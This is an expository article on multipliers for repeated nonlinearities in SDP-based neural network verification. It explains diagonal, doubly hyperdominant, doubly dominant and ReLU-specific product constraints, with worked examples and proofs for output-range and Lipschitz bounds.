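# Multipliers for repeated nonlinearities in neural network verification

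## What a multiplier is and what diagonal multipliers ignore

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network's output stays within stated limits. Unlike testing, a proof covers every input in a set, including those nobody thought to try. This matters where a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can alter its classification, or where a network controls a vehicle. One family of verification methods comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that studies feedback systems with imperfectly known parts. The analyst replaces the network's nonlinear functions with quadratic inequalities that those functions satisfy, then uses an optimization program to compute a bound on the output from the inequalities and the network's weights. The program also chooses a coefficient for each inequality, called a multiplier, and the tightness of the bound depends on which multipliers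 the analyst allows.

### The network and the two questions

A feedforward network passes its input x through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a scalar function φ, the activation, to every component of the result. The output layer only multiplies and adds. With one hidden layer the whole network is

v = W₀x + b₀,  w = Φ(v),  f(x) = W₁w + b₁.

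The vector v holds the neurons' inputs and w holds their outputs. Φ is a repeated nonlinearity because it applies the same function φ to each component of v. Common choices of φ are the ReLU max(0, v) and the hyperbolic tangent. Deeper networks fit the same pattern if every layer uses the same φ. Stacking the inputs of all hidden neurons into one vector v and their outputs into one vector w still gives w = Φ(v), and only the linear relation between x, v and w becomes more complicated.

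Two questions about f recur in this literature. The first is how large a weighted sum c·f(x) of the outputs can become over a given set X of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. The second is the value of the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. The Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs, not just those in X. If a classifier scores its top class at least m above every other class, no perturbation of Euclidean length up to m/(√2·L) can change the label, so halving the bound on L doubles the guaranteed radius.

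Exact answers are hard to compute. Calculating a Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*). Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, used mixed-integer programming to find the exact output range of random ReLU networks with ten inputs. This took an average of 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer and about 26 seconds with two, and they list no exact value for deeper networks. Practical methods therefore compute upper bounds. A bound from a sound method may be larger than the true value but never smaller.

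A network with two hidden neurons, for which both answers are plain, will serve as a running example:

f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(x), with φ = ReLU.

Here v = (x + 1, x). For x below −1, both neurons output 0, so f(x) = 0. Between −1 and 0, only the neuron with input x + 1 is active, so f(x) = x + 1. Above 0, both are active and their outputs differ by 1, so f(x) = 1. The function is therefore a ramp with range [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant 1.

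### How a quadratic constraint proves a bound

The inequalities start from a property that many activations share, called being slope-restricted on [0,1]. A function φ has this property if, when its input increases, its output never decreases and never rises by more than the input does. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid have it, as does the leaky ReLU, whose slope on the negative side is between 0 and 1. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) notes that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so [0,1] is a loose range for it. GELU and SiLU, both common in language models, decrease on part of the negative axis, so they are exceptions to the statement in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) that every activation used in deep learning has slopes between some α ≥ 0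 and some finite β.

Write δv for the difference between two inputs of φ and δw for the difference between the two outputs. Slope restriction means that δw lies between 0 and δv, whatever the sign of δv. Then δw and δv − δw never have opposite signs, and

δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0.

If φ(0) = 0, one of the two points can be the origin, and the inequality becomes w(v − w) ≥ 0. With u = v − w for the part of the input that the activation removes, this is wu ≥ 0. Some papers, including *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (2025), build the condition φ(0) = 0 into the definition of slope restriction. The sigmoid violates this condition, and the inequality fails at v = 0, where w = 1/2 and w(v − w) = −1/4. For such an activation, the analyst must first subtract φ(0) from w.

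An inequality of this kind, which is quadratic in (v, w) and holds whenever w = Φ(v), is called a quadratic constraint. In matrix form it is zᵀMz ≥ 0, where z stacks v and w, and M is the multiplier. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas append a constant 1 to z so that biases, input bounds and linear facts such as w ≥ 0 can be written in the same form.

The way in which such a constraint yields a proof is visible with a single neuron. Let w = φ(x), where φ is slope-restricted on [0,1] with φ(0) = 0, and let x range over [−1, 1]. The goal is to show that w ≤ d for some d as small as possible. The input set supplies the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 and the activation supplies w(x − w) ≥ 0. Give them non-negative weights γ and λ, and look for values such that

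γ(1 − x²) + 2λw(x − w) + 2(w − d) ≤ 0 for all real x and w.

Suppose such values exist. For any x in [−1, 1] and w = φ(x), the terms with γ and λ are non-negative. The remaining term must then be non-positive, which gives w ≤ d. The choice γ = λ = d = 1 works, because the left side then equals −(x − w)² − (w − 1)². This proves φ(x) ≤ 1 on the interval. For ReLU, this is the smallest possible bound, because ReLU equals 1 at x = 1.

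The left side is a quadratic form in the vector (x, w, 1), and it is non-positive everywhere exactly when its symmetric 3 × 3 matrix is negative semidefinite. The matrix's entries depend linearly on γ, λ and d, so this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimizing d subject to it is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem whose global minimum standard solvers can find. Control theorists call this argument the S-procedure. The same argument works for a large network, with a larger matrix. DeepSDP, the method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, solves this program for a full feedforward network to get a certified bound on the output over an input set. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) presents DeepSDP as the dual of a quadratically constrained optimization problem. In this dual, λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the activation's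 constraint, which is why it is called a multiplier.

The matrix inequality must hold for all pairs (x, w), including pairs that no activation can produce, which loosens the bound. Richer multipliers add valid constraints, each of which gives the solver another term with its own weight. The solver can set that weight to zero, so the optimal bound can only improve or stay the same, but the problem has more unknowns. The proof also requires every constraint to hold on the true network. If one fails for some input, the matrix inequality may still have a solution, and the solver will then return a false bound without any sign of the error.

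### The diagonal multiplier

For a layer or a whole network of n neurons, the standard construction adds up the neurons' own inequalities:

Σ λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i) ≥ 0, with λ_i ≥ 0.

In the matrix form zᵀMz, the multiplier M has a zero block in the upper left, the diagonal matrix Λ of the weights λ_i in both off-diagonal blocks, and −2Λ in the lower right. With these blocks, zᵀMz equals twice the weighted sum. M is called a diagonal multiplier because none of its entries multiplies a quantity from one neuron by a quantity from another. The solver chooses one weight λ_i per neuron.

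The constraint remains valid if the neurons have different activations, say ReLU in neuron 1, tanh in neuron 2 and a leaky ReLU in neuron 3, because the proof that term i is non-negative uses only the slope restriction of neuron i's own function and its value at 0. The SDPs for the mixed and uniform networks have the same matrices and therefore the same optimum. The bound d that the solver returns holds for every network with these weights and biases and any slope-restricted activations satisfying φ_i(0) = 0, so d cannot be lower than the worst case over this family, even if the actual network's maximum is much lower. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas also observe that summing the slope conditions neuron by neuron does not use the fact that the nonlinearities are identical.

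The missing information is quite concrete. Two neurons that share φ and receive the same input must return the same output. Take v_1 = v_2 = 1 with w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 0.76, the values of ReLU and tanh at that point. Each pair satisfies w_i(v_i − w_i) ≥ 0, so no choice of λ_1 and λ_2 can exclude the combination, although no single function could produce it. An inequality that does exclude it comes from applying the slope restriction to the inputs of two different neurons:

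(w_i − w_j)((v_i − v_j) − (w_i − w_j)) ≥ 0.

When v_i = v_j, the left side is −(w_i − w_j)², so the inequality holds only if the outputs w_i and w_j are equal. Expanding the left side gives coupling terms, which are products such as w_i v_j. The systematic way to weight these terms is to use doubly hyperdominant matrices, whose off-diagonal entries are nonpositive and whose row and column sums are nonnegative.

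A ReLU's output w_i is always either 0 or its input v_i, so w_i(v_i − w_i) is exactly zero and λ_i may take either sign, as *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows. Together with w_i ≥ 0 and w_i ≥ v_i, this equality describes ReLU completely, and DeepSDP uses all three facts. No other activation satisfies all three, so the argument from mixed networks no longer applies. Coupling can still tighten the bound, because the solver forms only weighted sums of the inequalities it is given. It does not multiply one neuron's inequality by another's, so a product such as w_i w_j ≥ 0 is available only if the analyst adds it.

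### One evaluation or two

The constraints on (v, w) above concern one evaluation of the network: a single input x, with the v and w that belong to it. This suits the output range. The Lipschitz constant compares two inputs x and x̂, and its proof needs inequalities about the differences δv = v − v̂ and δw = Φ(v) − Φ(v̂). An incremental quadratic constraint is a quadratic constraint on (δv, δw) that holds for every pair of evaluations. The diagonal version is

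Σ λ_i δw_i(δv_i − δw_i) ≥ 0, with λ_i ≥ 0,

and each term is non-negative directly by slope restriction. It does not require φ(0) = 0, since any constant added to φ cancels in the difference, and the sigmoid needs no correction here. Purely diagonal multipliers of this kind are still in use: *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) relies on them for slope-restricted activations.

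The proof of a Lipschitz bound has the same structure as before. For one hidden layer, δv = W₀δx and the change in the output is W₁δw. The solver looks for weights λ_i ≥ 0 and the smallest number ρ such that

2 Σ λ_i δw_i(δv_i − δw_i) + ‖W₁δw‖² − ρ‖δx‖² ≤ 0 for all δx and δw.

For the true network, the sum is non-negative, so ‖W₁δw‖² ≤ ρ‖δx‖² and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a single neuron with f = φ, setting λ = ρ = 1 makes the left side −(δx − δw)², which proves L ≤ 1. The biases b₀ and b₁ do not appear in the condition because they cancel when one evaluation is subtracted from the other. LipSDP, by Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, extends this condition to any number of layers and minimizes ρ to bound the Lipschitz constant.

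Incremental constraints are harder to satisfy than ordinary ones. If Φ(0) = 0, setting v̂ = 0 turns every incremental constraint into an ordinary one, but some ordinary constraints do not hold incrementally. For example, ReLU outputs are never negative, so w_i w_j ≥ 0 holds on one evaluation, but δw_i δw_j is negative if the output of neuron i rises between two evaluations while that of neuron j falls. The equality w(v − w) = 0 also fails for increments. When the input of a ReLU goes from −1 to 1, δv is 2 and δw is 1, so δw(δv − δw) equals 1. A negative λ_i is therefore sound for ReLU in an output bound but unsound in a Lipschitz bound.

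Coupling terms compare neuron i with neuron j, which is justified on one evaluation because the points (v_i, w_i) of all neurons lie on the graph of a single function. With two evaluations, the point (δv_i, δw_i) lies on the graph of the shifted function t ↦ φ(v̂_i + t) − φ(v̂_i), whose shape depends on the starting value v̂_i. Neurons that start from different values generally have different shifted functions, even though they share φ. For differences, the uniform network is therefore like the mixture of ReLU, tanh and leaky ReLU. The diagonal constraint still holds because it does not require neurons to share a function, but the coupled inequality is no longer justified. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues nevertheless included coupling terms in the most accurate variant of LipSDP, which Pauli and colleagues refuted with a counterexample.

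## Doubly hyperdominant multipliers for neurons that share an activation

### Comparing two neurons

Suppose two neurons apply the same nondecreasing function φ to their inputs v_1 and v_2. The neuron with the larger input then has an output at least as large as the other's, so

(φ(v_1) − φ(v_2))(v_1 − v_2) ≥ 0.

If φ is slope-restricted on [0,1], the removed part u = v − φ(v) is nondecreasing in v too, because a rise in v lifts φ(v) by at most the same amount. Apart from ties, the neuron with the larger input therefore has both the larger w and the larger u, and

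(w_1 − w_2)(u_1 − u_2) ≥ 0.

This is the coupled inequality of the previous section, written with u. It is stronger than monotonicity because, with v = u + w, the left side of the first inequality equals the left side of the second plus (w_1 − w_2)². Like an incremental constraint, the pair inequality does not need φ(0) = 0.

A layer or network of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Give each pair a weight λ_ij ≥ 0 and add up the inequalities. With e_i for the i-th unit vector, the result is

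wᵀTu ≥ 0, where T = Σ λ_ij (e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ over all pairs i < j.

The off-diagonal entries of T are −λ_ij. The i-th diagonal entry is the sum of λ_ij over all pairs that include neuron i, so every row and column of T sums to zero. T is the weighted Laplacian of a graph with one node per neuron and an edge of weight λ_ij between nodes i and j.

DeepSDP uses this matrix. For slopes in [0,1], it replaces Λ with T in the previous section's diagonal multiplier, and for ReLU it uses Λ + T. A pair may link neurons in different layers, provided the whole network uses one activation. Fazlyab and colleagues compare the layer number to the time index of a dynamical system that applies the same nonlinearity at every step, and they expect the coupling to matter most in deep networks. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* treats each pair inequality as a separate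 constraint, with λ_ij as its Lagrange multiplier.

### The running example over all inputs

One pair term is enough to settle the output range of the two-neuron network f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(x), even when x may be any real number. The two neuron inputs always differ by 1. Write d = w_1 − w_2 for the output of the network. Then u_1 − u_2 = 1 − d, and the pair inequality becomes d(1 − d) ≥ 0. Adding it with weight 1 to the quantity d − 1 gives

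(d − 1) + d(1 − d) = −(1 − d)² ≤ 0,

which proves d ≤ 1. For the lower end, −d + d(1 − d) = −d² ≤ 0 proves d ≥ 0. The certified range [0, 1] is the true range for ReLU. The proof used only slope restriction, so the same range is also valid, though loose, for other activations. With the sigmoid, for instance, the output never exceeds about 0.245.

Diagonal constraints certify no finite upper bound here. If they consist only of the slope inequalities w_i u_i ≥ 0, this follows from the mixed network of the previous section, in which neuron 1 is a ReLU and neuron 2 applies the zero function, which is also slope-restricted. Each neuron satisfies its own inequality, but the output max(0, x + 1) has no upper bound.

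Adding the ReLU facts w_i ≥ 0 and w_i ≥ v_i rules out the mixed network, but the solver still fails. To certify a bound t it would need numbers λ_1 and λ_2 of either sign, together with non-negative η_i and ν_i, such that

(w_1 − w_2 − t) + Σ λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i) + Σ η_i w_i + Σ ν_i(w_i − v_i) ≤ 0

for all real x, w_1 and w_2, with v_1 = x + 1 and v_2 = x. The left side contains the cross terms λ_1 x w_1 and λ_2 x w_2 but no term in x² that could absorb them. For fixed w_1 and w_2 it is a straight line in x, with slope λ_1 w_1 + λ_2 w_2 − ν_1 − ν_2. A line stays below zero for all x only if its slope is zero, and this must hold for every w_1 and w_2, so λ_1, λ_2, ν_1 and ν_2 all vanish. What remains is (1 + η_1)w_1 + (η_2 − 1)w_2 − t, which exceeds zero for large w_1 whatever t is. The pair term avoids the problem because x cancels in v_1 − v_2 before the multiplication takes place.

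Restricting x to an interval [−R, R] adds the inequality R² − x² ≥ 0, which supplies the missing square. The diagonal bound is then finite, but it grows with R. A certificate holds at every real point (x, w_1, w_2), including points that no network produces, so it also holds on average over any collection of points. The bound t therefore cannot be smaller than the average output of a collection that satisfies each constraint on average. Let a = (1 + √(1 + R²))/2 and take the two points (R, a + R/2, 0) and (−R, a − R/2, 0). They satisfy every diagonal constraint and every ReLU fact on average, and their average output is a, so t ≥ a. For R = 10, a is about 5.52, so diagonal constraints with the ReLU facts cannot certify a bound below about 5.52 on [−10, 10], where the true maximum is 1.

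### The general theorem and its proof

Diagonal matrices with non-negative entries and Laplacians are both doubly hyperdominant, since their off-diagonal entries are nonpositive and their row and column sums are non-negative. The theorem for the whole doubly hyperdominant class says that if φ is slope-restricted on [0,1] and φ(0) = 0, then

wᵀMu ≥ 0

for every doubly hyperdominant M and every input vector v. Vahedi Noori and colleagues state it in terms of v and w. Their multiplier has a zero block in the upper left, Mᵀ and M in the off-diagonal blocks and −(M + Mᵀ) in the lower right. The sign and sum conditions are linear in the entries of M, so the solver can choose M within the same semidefinite program.

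As a check, take M = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] and ReLU neurons with inputs v = (3, −1). Then w = (3, 0), u = (0, −1) and Mu = (1, −2), so wᵀMu = 3. This M is the identity plus the Laplacian of one pair with weight 1. The identity contributes w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 = 0 and the pair contributes (3 − 0)(0 + 1) = 3. Any symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrix splits this way, with pair weights λ_ij = −M_ij and diagonal weights equal to the row sums. For symmetric M, the theorem therefore follows from summing the inequalities already derived. Nonsymmetric matrices need a separate argument.

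We first add an imaginary neuron with input 0. Since φ(0) = 0, its w and u are both 0. We then extend M to a matrix M̂ by adding a row with the negatives of M's column sums, a column with the negatives of its row sums, and the sum of all its entries in the new corner. Every row and column of M̂ sums to zero. Its off-diagonal entries are still nonpositive because the row and column sums of M are nonnegative. The value of the form does not change because every new entry is multiplied by the new neuron's w or u, which are both 0.

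Next, choose a positive number r at least as large as every diagonal entry of M̂ and set S = I − M̂/r. All entries of S are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1, which makes S a doubly stochastic matrix. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann says that every such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, S = Σ α_k P_k. Rearranging gives

M̂ = Σ rα_k (I − P_k), with α_k ≥ 0.

It remains to show that Σ w_i u_i ≥ Σ w_i u_π(i) for each permutation π. This is the rearrangement inequality, by which the sum of products of two lists is largest when their entries are paired in order of size. The lists w and u are in the same order because both are nondecreasing functions of v, so pairing each w_i with u_i gives the largest sum. If another pairing matches the larger of two w's with the smaller of two u's, swapping the two u's changes the sum by the product of the gap between the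 w's and the gap between the u's, which is non-negative. Repeated swaps turn any pairing into the ordered one without lowering the sum. Each term I − P_k therefore gives a non-negative form, and so does their weighted sum M̂.

For the matrix in the check, the extended matrix has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. With r = 2, S has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, which is the average of the two cyclic shifts of three neurons. At the point v = (3, −1), one shift contributes 3 and the other 0, and their sum matches the direct calculation.

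The decomposition comes from Lee and Seiler's (2020) paper on optimization algorithms, *Finite Step Performance of First-order Methods Using Interpolation Conditions Without Function Evaluations*, where the repeated function is the gradient of a convex function, evaluated at successive iterates. They introduce these matrices to make the program smaller. Ten neurons and the imaginary one have 11! = 39,916,800 permutations, each with its own valid inequality, and a program with one weight for each would be too large to solve. The matrix M represents every weighted sum of these inequalities with only 100 entries. By their count, an R × R matrix of this kind never needs more than R² − 2R + 1 permutations, which is n² for n neurons plus the imaginary one.

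The proof uses φ(0) = 0 only for the imaginary neuron. If a matrix's rows and columns already sum to zero (Lee and Seiler say that it has zero excess), the proof needs neither that neuron nor the condition. Laplacians have this property, so the pair terms apply to the unshifted sigmoid. For a matrix with a positive row or column sum, we must first subtract 1/2 from the sigmoid.

### What a cycle of neurons adds to pairs

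Only matrices that are not symmetric give inequalities beyond the sums of pair and diagonal terms. One such inequality links three neurons in a cycle:

w_1(u_1 − u_2) + w_2(u_2 − u_3) + w_3(u_3 − u_1) ≥ 0.

Its matrix is M = [[1, −1, 0], [0, 1, −1], [−1, 0, 1]], which is not symmetric, whereas every combination Λ + T is. When w and u vary freely, different matrices give different forms, so no Λ + T can produce wᵀMu. Reversing the cycle gives Mᵀ, and adding the two directions gives the sum of the three pair terms, but the pair terms cannot express the choice of direction. If neuron 3 is the imaginary neuron of the proof, its w and u are 0 and the inequality becomes w_1(u_1 − u_2) + w_2u_2 ≥ 0, so even two real neurons have an inequality of this kind, with matrix [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

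For actual neurons the cycle inequality carries no new information. If all three pair inequalities hold at a point, w and u are in the same order there, and the rearrangement inequality yields the cycle inequality. The solver, however, cannot argue about order, and the averaging test from the running example shows what it misses. Consider three invented points:

- w = (1, 0, 0) and u = (1, 2, 0),
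- w = (0, 1, 0) and u = (0, 1, 2),
- w = (0, 0, 1) and u = (2, 0, 1).

Each pair term sums to 0 over the three points and each diagonal term w_i u_i sums to 1, so no weighting of these terms excludes the collection. The cycle term is −1 at each point and sums to −3, so including it excludes the collection. Whether adding the cycle term lowers the bound for a given network depends on the network's weights.

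Cycle inequalities also have a proof that does not mention order. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, uses the integral F of a monotone function φ. F is convex because its derivative φ never decreases, and convexity gives

(v_i − v_j)φ(v_i) ≥ F(v_i) − F(v_j).

If we add this inequality over each step around a cycle of neurons, every value of F appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving Σ w_i(v_i − v_π(i)) ≥ 0. The same argument works with u in place of v, because w is also monotone in u. For ReLU, u stays at 0 for all positive inputs, so the graph of w against u has a vertical piece, but this does not affect convexity. Turner applies the inequality to a single nonlinearity at two different times, which leads to the Zames–Falb filters used for feedback loops.

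*Absolute Stability via Lifting and Interpolation* (2022), which deals with feedback systems, keeps the values of F as extra unknowns. Lee and Seiler cancel them instead, because many algorithms use only gradients and because the values of F have no physical meaning in a feedback loop with, say, a saturation. They also show that the resulting bound is exact for gradients in enough dimensions, meaning that some function in their class comes as close to the bound as one likes. This requires a dimension of at least the number of steps plus the number of state variables per coordinate. The guarantee does not carry over to neurons, because they are scalar. For example, if the three invented points are read as a single point with three coordinates per neuron, they satisfy all the pair inequalities at once. Scalar neurons could do this only if w and u were in the same order.

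### Other slope intervals and odd activations

The constraints above are unsound for GELU and SiLU, which are not slope-restricted on [0,1]. For example, between v = −2 and v = −0.75, GELU falls from −0.046 to −0.170. So w changes by −0.12 and u by 1.37, and the product of these changes is negative.

The repair is to use the correct slope interval. If the slopes of φ lie between μ and ν, then w − μv and νv − w are both nondecreasing in v. The ordering argument goes through with these two lists in place of w and u, and for φ(0) = 0 it gives

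(w − μv)ᵀM(νv − w) ≥ 0

for every doubly hyperdominant M. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* credits this general form to Fetzer and Scherer in 2017. The slopes of GELU lie within [−0.13, 1.13] and those of SiLU within [−0.1, 1.1], and both functions vanish at 0, so the theorem covers them. At the two GELU points above, the differences become 0.04 and 1.54, with a positive product.

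A wider interval gives a weaker constraint. For the running example with GELU, the pair inequality is (d + 0.13)(1.13 − d) ≥ 0, which certifies outputs between −0.13 and 1.13 instead of the 0 and 1 that the interval [0,1] would give. The loss of tightness can be greater in larger problems. When μ is negative and ν is positive, the expanded form contains the term −μν vᵀMv, which is never negative for a doubly hyperdominant M, so the rest of the matrix inequality has to compensate for it.

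Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, state the theorem for slopes strictly below ν but apply it to ReLU with ν = 1, although ReLU has slope exactly 1 for positive inputs. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) repeat the definition in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*. Their use of the theorem is still sound, because the rearrangement inequality allows the ties that a slope of 1 can create in the list νv − w.

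For odd activations, those with φ(−v) = −φ(v), positive off-diagonal entries are possible as well. Tanh is odd, and so is the sigmoid after subtracting 1/2. If the point (v_2, w_2) lies on the graph of an odd function, so does (−v_2, −w_2). Comparing neuron 1 with this mirror image of neuron 2 gives

(w_1 + w_2)(u_1 + u_2) ≥ 0,

whose matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]] has positive off-diagonal entries. The general class consists of the doubly dominant matrices, in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise in its column. *On Dual of LMIs for Absolute Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Feedback Systems* (2024) defines both classes side by side. Every doubly hyperdominant matrix is also doubly dominant.

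The proof for this class needs no new inequality. Each of the n neurons is given a mirror image, so 2n neurons share one φ. Each negative off-diagonal entry M_ij remains a coupling between neurons i and j, and each positive one becomes a negative coupling between neuron i and the mirror image of j. The same couplings are added with neurons and mirror images exchanged. The resulting 2n × 2n matrix is doubly hyperdominant, and its bilinear form equals 2wᵀMu.

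Doubly dominant multipliers need an odd activation. At v = (3, −1), the product in the inequality for the pair and its mirror image is 0.41 for tanh. For ReLU it is (3 + 0)(0 − 1) = −3, which violates the inequality, so a solver that used these multipliers on a ReLU network could return a false bound. For filters over time, *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds* (Heath, Carrasco and Altshuller, 2020) covers an intermediate case, where a monotone φ need not be odd but lies between two odd functions. It allows the terms that depend on oddness, but counts them more heavily the further apart the two functions are.

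### For which functions the class is complete

The theorem does not establish whether a valid matrix M can lie outside the doubly hyperdominant class. Willems and Brockett settled this for monotone functions in 1968. They showed that the inequality holds for every finite set of points on the graph of every monotone function with φ(0) = 0 if and only if M is doubly hyperdominant. *Absolute Stability via Lifting and Interpolation* credits them as the first to construct all valid quadratic inequalities for a monotone nonlinearity.

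Three simple functions are enough to prove the "only if" part for the form wᵀMu when the activation's slope is restricted to [0,1]. Suppose M gives a valid inequality for all three.

- With ReLU, give neuron i the input 1, neuron j the input −1 and all others the input 0. Only w_i = 1 and u_j = −1 are nonzero, so the form equals −M_ij and M_ij cannot be positive.
- With the shifted ReLU max(0, v − 1), give neuron i the input 2 and all others the input 1. Then w_i = 1 is the only nonzero output and every u equals 1. The form is the sum of row i, which therefore cannot be negative.
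- With the saturation that follows v between 0 and 1 and is constant outside, use the same inputs with neuron j in place of i. Now every output is 1 and only u_j = 1 is nonzero, so the form is the sum of column j.

Any matrix outside the class therefore fails for at least one of these functions at an input that is easy to write down. This completeness covers only inequalities built from products w_i u_j, not those that also contain products such as w_i w_j or a constant. It also holds only for the class of slope-restricted functions with φ(0) = 0 as a whole, so an analyst who knows only that much about φ can add nothing to M.

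*On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) shows that the converse also holds, so the multipliers characterize the input-output pairs of monotone functions exactly. For finitely many neurons, if the pairs (u_i, w_i) satisfy every doubly hyperdominant inequality, then they satisfy all the pair inequalities and w_i u_i ≥ 0. The points and the origin can then be put in one common order, and joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a monotone graph. This argument needs only the pair and diagonal inequalities, and the cycles matter only because the solver works with weighted sums.

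Willems included the theory in his 1971 book *The Analysis of Feedback Systems*. The original multipliers of O'Shea and of Zames and Falb concerned one scalar nonlinearity at many times. Control engineers whose systems contain several identical components, such as saturating actuators, later extended them to many copies of the nonlinearity at the same time. D'Amato and colleagues treated such repeated nonlinearities in 2001. In *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, Kulkarni and Safonov (2001) derived the largest class of bounded linear operators that preserve the positivity of repeated monotone nonlinearities. Turner, Postlethwaite and Kerr consider the multipliers' lack of symmetry the important gain in the work of Safonov and colleagues, because it let engineers prove stability for systems that earlier multipliers could not handle. In a neural network, the corresponding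 gain is the cycle terms that pairwise multipliers, such as DeepSDP's, leave out.

The doubly hyperdominant class is generally not complete for a single known activation. Tanh, for example, also admits all doubly dominant matrices. With ReLU, w_i is never negative, u_j is never positive, and w_i u_i is always zero, so wᵀMu is non-negative whenever the off-diagonal entries of M are nonpositive, whatever the row and column sums are. The sum conditions were needed because of the shifted ReLU and the saturation, and a ReLU network contains neither.

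## Stronger coupling constraints when the activation is ReLU

The doubly hyperdominant constraints are sound for a ReLU network in a single evaluation, but they also hold for every other slope-restricted function with φ(0) = 0. When every neuron is a ReLU, stronger constraints are available, and adding them makes the doubly hyperdominant ones redundant.

### Two classes of constraints

Let s = w − v, which is −u in the earlier notation. ReLU splits its input into a positive part w and a negative part s. An input of 3 gives w = 3 and s = 0, and an input of −1 gives w = 0 and s = 1. Every neuron therefore satisfies

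w_i ≥ 0,  s_i ≥ 0,  w_i s_i = 0.

These three relations, given in the first section, describe ReLU completely. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses them to turn a ReLU network into a quadratic program.

The equality w_i s_i = 0, or complementarity, yields the diagonal constraint Σ λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i) = 0 with weights of either sign. The two inequalities yield coupling terms. A product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, so w_i w_j, w_i s_j and s_i s_j are all at least zero for every pair of neurons, and so is any sum of them with non-negative weights:

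wᵀAw + 2wᵀBs + sᵀCs ≥ 0, where A, B and C have no negative entries.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, write out these product constraints entry by entry and merge them with the complementarity terms. Since w_i s_i is zero, the diagonal entries of B may take any value and only its off-diagonal entries must be non-negative, which makes B a Metzler matrix. In terms of v and w, the merged multiplier has C in the upper left, (−C − B)ᵀ in the upper right, −C − B in the lower left, and A + C + B + Bᵀ in the lower right.

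### A network that needs a product term

The products follow from the sign conditions, so they exclude no point that satisfies the three relations, but the solver cannot form them by itself. A network with two hidden layers of one neuron each shows how much this matters:

f(x) = φ(−φ(x)).

The inner ReLU never returns a negative number, so the outer one always receives zero or less and f is zero everywhere. Here v_1 = x, v_2 = −w_1 and the output is w_2. Complementarity of the outer neuron gives w_2² = −w_1 w_2, and w_1 w_2 ≥ 0 then forces w_2 to be zero. The solver can reproduce this argument. To certify w_2 ≤ t, it gives the same weight λ > 0 to complementarity and to the product:

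(w_2 − t) + λw_2(−w_1 − w_2) + λw_1 w_2 = w_2 − t − λw_2².

The right side is never positive if t = 1/(4λ). A large enough λ therefore certifies any positive bound, even if x can be any real number.

Without the product w_1 w_2, the bound depends on the size of the input set. Suppose x ranges over [−R, R], and apply the averaging test of the previous section to the two points (x, w_1, w_2) = (R, R, 0) and (−R, −R, R). At both points w_1 s_1 and w_2 s_2 are zero. The averages of w_1, w_2, s_1 and s_2 are 0, R/2, 0 and R/2, so the sign conditions hold on average, although w_1 is negative at the second point. The only nonzero product w_i s_j is w_1 s_2 = R² at the first point, so every doubly hyperdominant form is non-negative at both points. The average output is R/2, so no combination of these constraints can certify a bound below R/2.

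The diagonal constraints already certify this value, R/2, with λ_1 = 1/(2R), λ_2 = 1/R, weight 1/2 on w_1 ≥ 0 and weight 1/(4R) on R² − x² ≥ 0. The pair terms and cycle terms of the previous section do not improve on it, but the product w_1 w_2 does, because its average over the two points is −R²/2. For such a small network, interval arithmetic would also find the answer, because it shows that v_2 cannot be positive. In larger networks, many neurons can be active for some inputs and inactive for others, and intervals alone do not determine their state.

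The two neurons in this argument need not share an activation. The pair inequality of the previous section compares two points on one graph, whereas w_1 w_2 ≥ 0 depends only on the sign of each output. This coupling comes from knowing each neuron's activation, so it would still be available if some neurons had a different activation whose output has a known sign.

### Why Zames–Falb terms add nothing

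The static Zames–Falb constraints are wᵀMu ≥ 0 with M doubly hyperdominant. Split M into its diagonal part D and the rest, and write the rest as −P. Since the off-diagonal entries of M are nonpositive, P has no negative entries. With u = −s, the constraint becomes

wᵀMu = wᵀDu + wᵀPs.

The term wᵀDu is the sum of D_ii w_i(v_i − w_i), a complementarity term. The term wᵀPs is a sum of products w_i s_j with non-negative weights. The solver can already use both, so adding M yields no new inequalities. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use this argument to prove that the Zames–Falb terms do not change the class of multipliers. In their numerical example with four ReLUs in a feedback loop, the curves computed with and without these terms were indistinguishable.

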